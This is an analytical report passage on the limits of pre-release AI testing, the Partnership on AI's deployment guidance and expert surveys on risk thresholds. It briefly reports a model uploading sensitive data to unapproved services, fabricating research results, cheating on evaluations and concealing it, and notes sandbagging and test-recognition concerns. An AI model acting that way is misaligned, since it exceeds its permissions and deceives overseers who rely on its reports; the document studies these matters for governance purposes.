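| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

Whether a bound is good enough depends on the harm. Three thousand rude replies might be tolerable, but ten usable sets of instructions for a biological weapon would not be.

According to Transformer, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to in 0.251 per cent of a set of real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. This included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. At that rate, a test of 100 similar tasks would find no such behaviour 78 per cent of the time, and a test of 1,000 would find none about 8 per cent of the time.

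The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the testers notice every failure, that the model and its safeguards stay the same after the test, and that the prompts are a random sample of real use. Each assumption can fail:

- If the 1,000 prompts are really 20 scenarios, each reworded 50 times, and the model treats every rewording alike, the testers have only 20 independent trials. The bound rises from 0.3 per cent to about 14 per cent.
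- If the software or person grading the replies catches only half the failures, the bound doubles to 0.6 per cent.
- If the developer updates the model or connects it to new tools, the old bound no longer applies to it.

The assumption of a random sample is the hardest to meet. Suppose 2 per cent of real use is long coding sessions, the test includes none, and the model fails in a quarter of them. It will fail in 0.5 per cent of all uses, or 50,000 times in 10 million, which is well above the bound. A million more trials of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Attackers make real use differ even more from the test, because they look for prompts on which the model fails.

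OpenAI tries to close this gap with "deployment simulation". Researchers take real conversations with an earlier model and have the new model reply instead. These prompts resemble real use much more closely than prompts experts write to trap the model. But they come from people who were using the earlier model, and users tend to give a more capable model longer and riskier jobs.

### Longer tasks are harder to score

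As models improve, testers need longer tasks, which are harder to measure well. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original time horizons. The update added tasks estimated to take humans much longer than the original ones.

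METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement and that software cannot easily grade. Newsroom America describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A coding score would not reveal either result, so a long time horizon does not show that a model can do the rest of a researcher's job.

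Even for tasks with checkable answers, someone has to time people doing them. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work. With so few attempts per task, the human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more robust than the figure for any one model.

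The trend still depends on which tasks are in the test. In January, METR (2026) reported that revising its set of tasks had changed its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The same proportional increase in task length may also be harder for a model at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that the difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

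Benchmark horizons may also overstate what models do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation and from differences in how the companies measure tasks, but its size is a strong reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can give a model.

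### When is a flawed test still useful?

Developers have to use whatever evidence they have to decide whether to release a model, and a flawed test may be better than none. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol supports this view. METR could not get a robust estimate of the model's time horizon, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which together suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

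Such a judgement is reasonable when the model is far from the threshold. An error of a factor of 2.3 makes no difference if the threshold is a hundred times higher than the estimate. It would matter if a company had promised stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 20 hours, because METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours means the model could be below or above that limit. Flawed tests are also better at ranking models than at measuring the distance between them. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has units of equal size, so a small rise in a score could be a large rise in ability.

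Tests usually give stronger evidence that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a well-protected system during a test has shown that it can, even if the other tasks were poorly chosen. If it fails, the testers have to rule out weak elicitation, too few attempts and deliberate underperformance before concluding that it lacks the ability. They often have only a few days and limited access to the model to do this.

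Several flawed tests can make up for one another only if their flaws differ. The same cheating could have distorted the other benchmark scores that METR used, and a long-term trend cannot rule out a sudden jump. Shared flaws are most serious with models that recognise tests, since one hidden change in behaviour could affect every result.

METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report cheating and attempts to conceal it, the company would probably have noticed more dangerous tendencies as well. By the same reasoning, a much cleaner record from the next model would be harder to interpret, since its developer may have fixed the problem or training may have taught the model to avoid detection. METR says that an ordinary evaluation before release is not enough to tell which happened, because that would take deep access to the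 developer's internal systems.

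## What did the Partnership on AI's protocols ask of model providers?

A developer that cannot rely on test results alone also needs rules for releasing a model, including which outsiders examine it first and who can withdraw it if something goes wrong. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities, campaign groups and media organisations, set out to write such rules in 2023. Three companies had already published a much shorter list.

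### The companies' list

Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, published seven recommendations in June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) recommends that providers publish rules against misuse and enforce them, for example by limiting how many requests a customer can send. Providers should also evaluate their models, reduce harmful behaviour and document the weaknesses that remain. They should build teams with varied backgrounds, share what they learn about safety, and treat the workers in their supply chain with respect.

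Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent statements of support, as did Percy Liang of Stanford University. Liang added that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result, and wanted more people from universities, industry and civil society to take part. VentureBeat (2022) found the recommendations "rather abstract" and pointed out that nobody could enforce them, even against companies that signed up. The Partnership could address Liang's concern by bringing in people from outside the industry, but it had no power to make companies comply.

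### From protocols to guidance

The Partnership formed a steering committee on safety-critical AI in December 2022. Its members came from Anthropic, DeepMind, IBM and Meta, and from organizations outside the industry, including the Alan Turing Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union. In April 2023 the Partnership announced that it would develop "shared protocols" for releasing large-scale models (*PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety*).

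The Partnership started with deployment, the process of getting a model from its developer to its users, because many consumer products can run on a single model and because release decisions affect how widely a model spreads and what people can do with it. It thought voluntary norms were worth considering because nobody yet knew the technology's full effects. It wanted a wide range of people to help write them because experts disagreed about which risks mattered most. In July it added, in *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* (2023), that the protocols would complement regulation, not replace it, and would set out how to "disclose, measure, and mitigate risks".

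The protocols had become "guidance" by the time the Partnership released *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) in London on 24 October, about a week before the British government's AI safety summit. More than 40 institutions had taken part. Eight of the 15 working group members came from companies: Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Partnership warns readers not to take the text as the view of the members or their employers, so taking part did not commit a company to following it.

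### How a provider gets its list

The guidance is a website where a provider describes its model and its release plans. The provider first chooses one of three classes of model, and should choose the more capable class if the model could fit two.

| Class | Signs that a model belongs in it | Examples given |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised narrow purpose | Does one well-defined task and offers little scope for misuse | Music generation |
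| Advanced narrow and general purpose | Produces convincing text, images or audio, works in many contexts, or could help an attacker | GPT-4, Claude, voice impersonation |
| Paradigm-shifting or frontier | Goes well beyond current capabilities or computing resources, shows new self-learning abilities, or acts directly in the world | Extremely large multimodal models |

The Partnership placed GPT-4 in the middle class, even though it was among the most capable public models in October 2023. The Partnership evidently meant the frontier class mainly for future models. But according to the website, any one of the signs is relevant, and one sign is the ability to carry out commands or actions in the real world. Read literally, that would now put almost every coding agent on sale in the frontier class, including those much less capable than the best.

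The provider next chooses a type of release. In an open release, it publishes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. In a restricted release, customers use the model through an interface the provider controls. In closed development, the provider keeps the model inside the company, apart from limited outside testing. In a research release, it demonstrates an idea without offering a finished product.

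The Partnership encourages providers to repeat the process, as needed, when an update greatly expands a model's abilities, brings new risks or opens up new uses. Its examples are adding video to a text-only model and connecting a model to live databases.

The website then selects from 22 guidelines. Each contains baseline practices, which are the suggested minimum, and most add recommended practices that go further.

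| Stage | Guidelines | A baseline practice | A recommended practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 5 | Describe the planned tests and safety work in a "pre-systems card" before research begins | Write a "safety case" explaining why the model is safe enough to develop |
| Before release | 6 | Let outside researchers test the model | Use panels and focus groups too |
| After release | 4 | Set criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring the model | Contribute anonymised data to shared incident databases |
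| Societal impact | 7 | Pay data workers more than the local living wage | Survey workers about their conditions |

The protocols list regular public reports on how people use a model and break its rules only as a recommended practice. The baseline practice is to take part in joint work on reporting standards, so a provider can meet the minimum without ever publishing a report.

### One model, released in two ways

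Suppose a company builds a model that is well ahead of its rivals and can operate a computer by itself. It plans to sell access through a restricted interface, so all 22 guidelines apply. The company should forecast the model's abilities before development, test smaller versions, and try the model in limited settings before full release. It should also bring in outside evaluators and red-teamers, verify who its customers are, and watch for misuse. If something goes badly wrong, it can suspend the model for everyone.

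If the company decides to publish the weights instead, the website gives it no checklist, only advice to begin with a staged or restricted release. The Partnership on AI says open access "may become viable if adequate safeguards are demonstrated". Its diagram shows the guidance growing longer for more capable models and more available releases, but it has no guidelines for the most capable models in the most available type of release.

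The closest comparison is a checklist the Partnership on AI published in November 2024 for the open release of models in the next lower class. It shows which practices would have to change.

| Practice | Restricted interface (frontier) | Open weights (one class down) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and outside testers look for dangerous behaviour | Testers also retrain the model to see whether its safeguards come off |
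| Preventing misuse | Identity checks, request limits and content filters | Safeguards that are hard to remove, and a licence that bans harmful uses |
| Monitoring | The provider monitors use continuously | The provider follows public forums and user reports, and hosting services monitor use on their own machines |
| Withdrawal | The provider can restrict, suspend or retire the model | The provider can end support or change the licence, but copies stay in use |

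Several of the substitutes are weak. The Partnership concedes that licences are hard to enforce once a model circulates freely, and that research on safeguards that survive retraining is at an early stage. Its advice to hold back the weights of frontier models is therefore sensible, and in one respect stricter than any checklist. But it gives no test for when a company has waited long enough, so outsiders have very little basis for criticizing a company that publishes the weights anyway.

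The Partnership on AI's checklist for closed development has only eight guidelines for a company that keeps its model in-house. They include red teaming and security but not public reporting, incident reporting or a separate outside evaluation. A shorter list makes sense if most of the danger comes from public use, but it looks less adequate after the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during safety testing.

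### Could an auditor apply the guidance?

An agreed test needs a defined harm, a measure, a procedure, a pass mark, a tester with suitable access, and a rule about publication. The Partnership on AI's guidance is strongest on harms and publication. It lists 16 dangers, from hate speech and loss of privacy to help with biological weapons, but each provider decides which to test for.

Under the protocols, a provider of a restricted frontier model should publish its test methods, evaluation criteria, results and known gaps. It should also publish a "key ingredient list", which can include the model's computing power, its architecture and the approach to training data. The provider may hold back details that would be dangerous to share. These requirements are useful because they would let outsiders see which criteria a company had chosen, but they don't specify which criteria it should choose.

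The protocols contain almost no measures or pass marks. The November 2024 checklist for restricted frontier models, one of three under the title *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, lists red teaming as a step for providers but doesn't specify how many attackers to use or how long they should try. If the attackers find a problem, the provider should "address identified risks and adapt deployment plans accordingly", which could mean anything from adding a content filter to cancelling the release. For severe risks to jobs, providers set their own thresholds for disclosure after consulting experts and affected communities.

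The clearest exception is that providers should pay data labelers more than the local living wage, or use contractors who do. An auditor could check this against payroll records once there was agreement on which estimate of the living wage to use. The guidance has no comparable number for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The Partnership on AI's guidance asks providers to give outside evaluators "sufficient model access, computational resources, and time". One company could call three months of deep access sufficient, and another could say the same of three days of ordinary user access. Because the wording fits both arrangements, it fails ICAEW's check for vagueness. The guidance also says independent auditors should follow "prevailing best practices", but the Partnership wrote it partly because the field lacked shared best practices, and a note acknowledges that robust third-party auditing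 "remains an open challenge". The guidance does not appoint anyone to check whether a provider has followed it.

### Why the Partnership left so much open

Much of this was deliberate. In its press release, the Partnership on AI (2023) described the practices as "intentionally designed for flexibility" because both the technology and its regulation were changing. It had written in July that nobody could anticipate every risk or know the definitive way to handle it. It hoped that other groups would develop more specific guidance and tools from its own guidance, which it did not intend as a complete set of instructions.

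The Partnership also wanted safety measures to fit the model and how it reaches users. In *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024), it argued that special measures for open models are justified only when openness increases the risk. A single rule for all models would either burden harmless ones or restrict dangerous ones too little.

Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified go out of date quickly, so a score written into the guidance in October 2023 would probably be useless by now. This supports flexibility about which tests to use, but some of the gaps have little to do with particular tests. The Partnership could have set a minimum period for outside evaluation or told providers to write down their pass marks before seeing the results, and neither rule would have gone out of date as quickly as a benchmark.

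The makeup of the Partnership's working group may also have encouraged general wording. More than half of its members came from companies that would have had to meet any number the group agreed on. Those companies' products and release strategies differed widely, which would have made it hard to agree on a common number, though this is not evidence that they resisted stricter rules. Some supporters also wanted binding rules. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, who sat on the steering committee, called the guidance a critical contribution and said that documented harms urgently needed updated regulation.

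### The comments and the 2024 versions

The public could comment on the guidance until 15 January 2024. According to *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* (2024), the Partnership's account of what it had learned, commenters stressed that model providers could not be solely responsible for safety. Other companies adapt models, host them and build them into products. In April 2024 the Partnership and GitHub, a platform for sharing software, brought together 50 experts to discuss how these companies should divide the work for open models.

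*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024) followed in July and listed 15 measures, along with the companies best placed to carry out each one. Several companies need to share the work of preventing, for example, sexual images made without a person's consent. A provider can remove harmful images from its training data, but somebody else may retrain the model to produce them. A hosting service can then refuse to host the altered model, and an app developer can add detection software and a way for users to report abuse.

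The three checklists of November 2024 drew on this work. The Partnership is more candid about difficulties in the one for open models, where it admits, for example, that no robust watermark exists for text and that reviewing every model before a hosting service accepts it would be awkward for developers who revise their models often. The checklist for restricted frontier models still relies on "sufficient" access and "prevailing best practices".

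The Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice* (2024) reports that participants at an October 2024 workshop with MLCommons, a group that builds shared tests, discussed keeping part of each test set private so that developers could not train on it. The restricted-release checklist contains no such rule, although more precise ideas like this one were available by then. The Partnership intended the checklists partly as material for regulators, including the drafters of the European Union's code of practice.

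### Did providers follow it?

In 2023 the Partnership promised to publish case examples or analysis each year, through a public reporting process, to show how the guidance worked in practice. Two progress reports come closest to this, covering what providers disclose after release about how their models are used, effects on society, incidents and rule-breaking, and user feedback.

*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (Pratt and Tanjaya, 2025) found that providers collected some of this information but generally did not share it. Anthropic's reports on how people used its models were an early exception. The first obstacle the paper lists is the lack of agreed standards, templates and responsibilities, which lets each organisation say that reporting is another's job. The 2023 guidance had already asked providers to help develop reporting standards.

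According to Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the next report covered 13 providers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and divided the four practices into 19 processes. The Partnership's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) says the leading providers made significant progress in sharing information about use and moderate progress elsewhere. The other providers made only limited progress in reporting incidents and violations. The Partnership's summary rates their progress in sharing information about use as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.

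The public now knows more about what people do with these models, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report sexual images of children, but the extent of other misuse is unknown. They report environmental effects in different ways, which makes comparison difficult. They have published no research on the abuse of workers or the sourcing of labour, so outsiders have little evidence to judge even whether providers follow the living-wage rule.

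These results do not show how much effect the guidance had. A company may publish usage data because a law requires it or because the figures are good publicity. The two reports also leave out most of the practices that come before release. Pratt and Tanjaya write that documentation and governance practices had become more alike at that stage, but they credit policymakers and industry initiatives in general.

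*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a separate annual ranking, gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Its creators had added new indicators and companies, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how their models were used and what impact they had after release. The first two are on the Partnership's ingredient list, and companies could have disclosed all of this without a new benchmark.

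### From guidance to assurance

Since 2025 the Partnership has turned to assurance, which it defines as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. In *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, published in February 2026, it says that assurance needs criteria, methods for applying them, and people with the skills to do so, and it describes current efforts as "fragmented and incomplete". The Partnership looks largely to governments and standards bodies for the criteria. Its 12 recommendations include support for international standards and rules that would give outside assessors the access they need. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (Dias, 2026) treats setting criteria and building the capacity to apply them as separate tasks for developing economies.

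*Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* (Pratt, 2026) reports that demand for independent assurance is low and that monitoring after release is the service clients request least. Companies don't know what regulators expect, are unsure what an assessor can offer, and worry about exposing their systems. At a workshop in Glasgow, 52 per cent of participants named low demand as one of the biggest gaps. When asked what would help, 46 per cent of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41 per cent chose more transparency, such as public registers and incident reports. Many people at such a workshop stand to gain from more assurance, but the poll suggests that they don't expect companies to buy it unprompted.

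Insurance is unlikely to solve this soon. An insurer could require an independent assessment before covering an AI company, as it might require a survey before insuring a ship. But in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* (2026), the Partnership warns that insurers need many of the things assessors lack, and that insurance mainly deals with legal liability.

The Partnership's position on mandatory requirements has also developed. In 2023 it offered voluntary guidance to complement regulation. By 2025 Pratt and Tanjaya were recommending that policymakers examine where to require reporting, especially when companies' incentives conflict with the public interest.

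Pratt describes a proposal from the Glasgow summit for "process standards", which would set out how to conduct a rigorous evaluation without fixing the questions or the score. Such a standard could specify the access and time that the 2023 guidance described only as "sufficient", and it would still apply if the benchmark changed. Assessors would still have to decide the pass mark, which is why Pratt adds that the approach depends on assessors whom people trust.

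## What have experts agreed on when asked?

The Partnership on AI had to find wording that dozens of institutions could accept. Surveys avoid that problem because experts answer separately. Since 2023, researchers have run several surveys on how AI developers should manage risk. The experts agreed on many statements, but most were too general for an auditor to apply.

### Fifty statements and very little dissent

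Schuett and colleagues ran their survey of best practices between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They invited 92 specialists in AI safety and governance, and 51 answered. The survey contained 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. The term covered companies that openly aim to build artificial general intelligence, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, plus Microsoft and Meta, which do similar research. Thirty statements were compulsory, and between 36 and 39 people answered each of the 20 optional ones.

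Respondents answered on a five-point scale: strongly disagree (−2), somewhat disagree (−1), neither (0), somewhat agree (1) or strongly agree (2). They could also choose "I don't know", which did not count towards the averages.

On average, 85.2 per cent of respondents agreed with a statement, somewhat or strongly, and 4.6 per cent disagreed. The mean score across all 50 statements was 1.39. For seven practices, 50 of the 51 respondents agreed, or 98 per cent. They thought that companies should:

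- assess a model's risks before release
- test it for dangerous capabilities
- commission outside audits of it
- commission outside red teams
- restrict how people can use powerful models
- monitor models in use
- review their own research for possible harms before publishing it.

Notifying other AGI companies before deploying a powerful model scored lowest, at 0.44, and was the only practice without majority support. The next lowest were not releasing models far more capable than any existing one (0.64), letting rivals' researchers examine a model before release (0.72), warning people whom a model will harm (0.89) and notifying the government before release (0.90). Four of these five practices would give outsiders notice or access before release. An outside audit also gives outsiders access, but the company usually picks the auditor.

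### What an average of 1.9 means

Risk assessment before release had the highest average, 1.90 on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 51 people, 47 strongly agreed, three somewhat agreed and one neither agreed nor disagreed.

An average that close to the maximum leaves little room for hidden disagreement, but a lower one can conceal a good deal.

| Practice | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Neither | Disagree | Don't know | Mean |
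|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | 47 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.90 |
| Commission outside model audits | 43 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Don't open-source powerful models unless shown to be safe enough | 29 | 14 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Avoid creating hype about AGI | 17 | 27 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Adopt enterprise risk management | 14 | 15 | 6 | 3 | 13 | 1.00 |
| Notify other AGI companies before release | 4 | 12 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 0.44 |

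The statements on open-sourcing and hype have similar averages, but the one on open-sourcing would be much harder to write into a standard. Most respondents felt strongly about open-sourcing, and seven opposed restricting it. Most mildly favoured avoiding hype, and only one objected.

The results also depend on how "I don't know" answers are counted. Thirteen people gave that answer about enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for identifying and handling risks. The 29 who agreed make up 57 per cent of all respondents but 76 per cent of those with an opinion. Schuett and colleagues suspect that many respondents did not know the term.

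The scale records how strongly people agree with a statement, not how much of the practice they want. The top-rated statement calls for "extensive measures" to identify, analyse and evaluate risks. One respondent may have pictured a two-week internal review and another a year of outside testing, and both would have scored it 2.

### Were company staff keener than academics?

Schuett and colleagues report that respondents from AI companies agreed with the statements most strongly, with a mean of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. The difference between the companies and each of the other groups was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The researchers took some of the statements from what companies already did or planned to do, so company staff were partly rating their own employers' practices and plans.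 This may help explain why they agreed most, even though their companies would have to pay for the practices.

The difference between the groups is doubtful. The reported test statistic is far too large for a comparison of 25 people with 13, so the test must have compared individual ratings. Each person gave up to 50 ratings, and someone inclined to tick "strongly agree" will tend to do so repeatedly. Treating those ratings as independent makes the difference look more certain than it is.

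The paper's appendix also gives each group's mean for all 50 practices. A simple average of those means is 1.42 for the companies, 1.45 for academia and 1.34 for civil society, which puts the academics slightly ahead. The reported group sizes are inconsistent too, with 13 academics and 13 people from civil society in the main text but 11 of each in the appendix. The ranking of the three groups is therefore unreliable.

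None of the differences on individual practices was statistically significant, though some would be worth testing in a larger survey. Company staff averaged 0.55 on notifying the government before release, while academics averaged 1.45. Company staff averaged 1.36 on pausing development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities, while academics and civil society both averaged 1.91. Company staff were more willing than the others to let rivals' researchers examine their models. In a group of 11, one person moving from "strongly agree" to "neither" lowers the mean by 0.18, so small gaps mean little.

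### Agreement that costs nothing

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had two evaluators assess the survey. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025) reports that both rated it highly and found it valuable for policy, although the second evaluation involved a minor conflict of interest. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) lists two main limitations: the sample may contain too many safety-minded people, and it is hard to tell from agreement with an abstract statement what would happen in practice.

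Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that their invitation list was probably biased towards experts they knew, and that people who chose to answer may differ from those who did not. The list also leaned towards people with a record in AGI safety and governance. Engineers from aviation or nuclear power, who have long experience of safety rules, were largely missing. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and one at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the authors' institute. Experts who regard AGI as a distant or confused idea might have answered differently.

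The statements were deliberately abstract. They call for "appropriate" restrictions on use and "adequate" measures against espionage, without specifying when companies should start. Some respondents may have been thinking of the next year and others of the time when AGI is near. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording increased agreement, but called the result "a feature, not a bug". In their view, a survey can identify practices with broad support, and others can then work out the details.

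That is a fair defence of a first survey. Respondents took a median of 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds per statement for someone who answered all 50, which is too little time to settle the design of an audit. But until someone works out the details, the statements fail ICAEW's check for vagueness, because two very different audits would both satisfy them.

Schuett and colleagues also did not ask respondents for their reasons. A respondent might oppose notifying rival companies because the information could leak, because sharing it might break competition law, or because the rivals would ignore it. Each objection calls for a different remedy, and the scores do not show which objection a respondent had.

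Respondents could also support all 50 practices without weighing any trade-offs. For example, 45 of the 51 agreed that AI companies' information security should be proportional to their models' capabilities and eventually match or exceed that of intelligence agencies. They answered without being told what this would cost or how much it would slow research. Someone who strongly supports outside audits might change their mind if an audit delayed a release by three months while a rival went ahead. The company staff answered anonymously and as individuals, so their answers did not commit their employers.

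The researchers also held a workshop for the people they had invited, and 21 came. The participants listed a "lack of appropriate evaluation criteria" for model audits and tests of dangerous capabilities among the obstacles to best practices. Both practices were among those with 98 per cent support, so the field had agreed that companies should commission audits before it knew what the auditors should check.

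### What happens when experts have to choose?

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) made respondents choose between measures and asked for their reasons. They approached 303 experts, and 76 completed the survey. Some worked on AI safety, and others on critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

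Respondents rated 27 measures on whether each would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and harmful bias. They then picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

Three measures did well in both exercises. Each range below shows a measure's lowest and highest support across the risks.

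| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% |

Almost two-thirds of respondents put outside audits in their top ten of 27 measures. If they had chosen at random, each measure would have been on about 37 per cent of lists, so this is clear support. All eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend as priorities passed 40 per cent, but this is much weaker evidence of support because 40 per cent is only slightly above chance.

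Support for audits also persisted despite a large change in the sample. About half of the respondents in 2023 worked for AI companies, compared with 7.9 per cent, or six people, in Uuk's survey. However, at least three people took part in both surveys, and Noemi Dreksler of the Centre for the Governance of AI co-wrote both papers. The second result supports the first, but it is not a fully independent check.

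Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. This let respondents judge the measure itself, but it also removed most of the difficulties that make audits unreliable in practice. The researchers acknowledge that the results may therefore be too optimistic. They add that an expert who thinks a measure would reduce risk may not want companies to adopt it, because it might cost too much or do other damage.

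Respondents were more cautious in their written comments than in their ratings. At least 91 per cent treated every measure as technically feasible, but several of the 24 who commented on feasibility had doubts. Some questioned whether anyone could assess a model's risks before training it, since forecasts of its capabilities are poor. Respondents also pointed out that outside audits lack standardised methods and need independent, skilled auditors.

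The researchers had tried out an earlier list of measures on 15 attendees at a June 2024 conference. One attendee wrote that outside audits are "only powerful if acceptable risk is defined" and if models that fail stay off the market. General support for audits does not ensure either condition.

### What happens when the questions become specific?

Jonas Schuett, who led the 2023 survey, later led one on thresholds alone, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Most of those invited, 268, belonged to an expert network that advises the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The survey had 98 statements and used the same scale from −2 to 2. The researchers also ran a public consultation with 45 participants and published both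 sets of results in August 2025.

The survey covered four types of threshold:

- A *training compute threshold* is an amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks.
- A *capability threshold* concerns what a model can do and which safeguards would then be adequate.
- A *red line* is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, such as copying itself without human approval.
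- A *risk threshold* combines the probability of a harm with its severity, as in the aviation rule of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours.

The experts largely agreed on who should set, verify and enforce thresholds. They thought outsiders should be able to verify them (1.56, the highest score in the survey) and governments should be able to enforce them (1.46). They rejected letting companies alone set them (−1.43, the lowest score), although developers now do much of this themselves through their safety frameworks. They also opposed having governments alone set them (−0.42), but less firmly. They preferred panels that include governments, companies, researchers, civil society and the people affected (1.08). To check whether a model exceeds a threshold, they favored accredited third parties (1.28) over state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79).

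These answers are more useful for accountability than general support for "audits" because they indicate who should judge the developer. The experts agreed much less about which criteria the judges should apply.

The experts agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable (mean 1.20). The mean was only 0.28 on whether any thresholds should use compute, and answers varied more than on any other statement. The standard deviation was 0.97, about one step on the scale, so the experts were divided but not clustered at opposite extremes.

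Participants in the consultation gave good reasons for and against basing a limit on training compute. Compute is easy to measure, and outsiders can verify it before anyone has tested the model. But it is a poor proxy for danger, because a dangerous model could fall below the limit if a better training method produced the same abilities with a tenth of the computation.

Private-sector respondents were also less supportive than the others of using compute to select models for closer examination (a mean of −0.17 against 0.79) and of having companies notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). The gap over notifying a public body resembles the one over notifying governments in 2023, but the private-sector group may have been very small. All the means that the paper reports for this group in such comparisons are multiples of one-twelfth,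 which suggests that it included only about a dozen people.

A regulator could set only an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable, or add a lower limit, below which a risk needs no further action. The experts supported both the upper limit (mean score 1.25) and the lower one (0.91) when asked about them separately. But a statement that combined them into two tiers, one for unacceptable risks and one for broadly acceptable risks, had a mean score of 0.02. Some respondents may have wanted more than two tiers, an option that scored 0.50. Others may not have noticed that they had already approved both limits. Either way, the result depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question.

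The experts agreed that risk thresholds need a justification (1.42), but they did not strongly support any method of justifying them. The three leading methods were expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61), and weighing costs against benefits (0.59). The experts were neutral about using the risks that people accept in everyday life, such as driving (−0.02). They also tended to agree that limits from other industries may not suit AI (0.82), which makes their support for that method doubtful.

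Suppose a regulator wants to set the highest acceptable yearly probability that a model helps someone kill 1,000 people. If it borrowed a limit from the nuclear industry, it would have to explain why a limit for reactors should apply to a chatbot. If it weighed the model's risks against its benefits, it would have to put a value on those benefits, and it could end up accepting a higher risk from a more useful model. If it asked experts, it would have to decide whose opinions to count. These methods could produce very different limits, and the survey gives little reason to prefer one.

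The same pattern appears in other parts of the survey.

| What the experts agreed on | Mean | A detail that someone has to settle | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds should have a justification | 1.42 | Base risk thresholds on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| There should be a threshold for unacceptable risk | 1.25 | Apply a strict rule, such as a ban on deploying a model that exceeds a risk threshold | 0.00 |
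| Different types of threshold should use different measures | 1.13 | Define some thresholds by training compute | 0.28 |

The experts strongly agreed that a company should examine a model further if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49), but on average they neither supported nor opposed a ban on deploying it. The ban matters most for an agreed test, because a pass mark is also a strict rule, and a model that misses it fails. The experts were neutral mainly because current methods of estimating risk are unreliable. Their worry is sensible, since a bad estimate could keep a safe model off the market or let a dangerous one through. But without some rule about what follows, a company could keep examining the model until it found a reason to release it.

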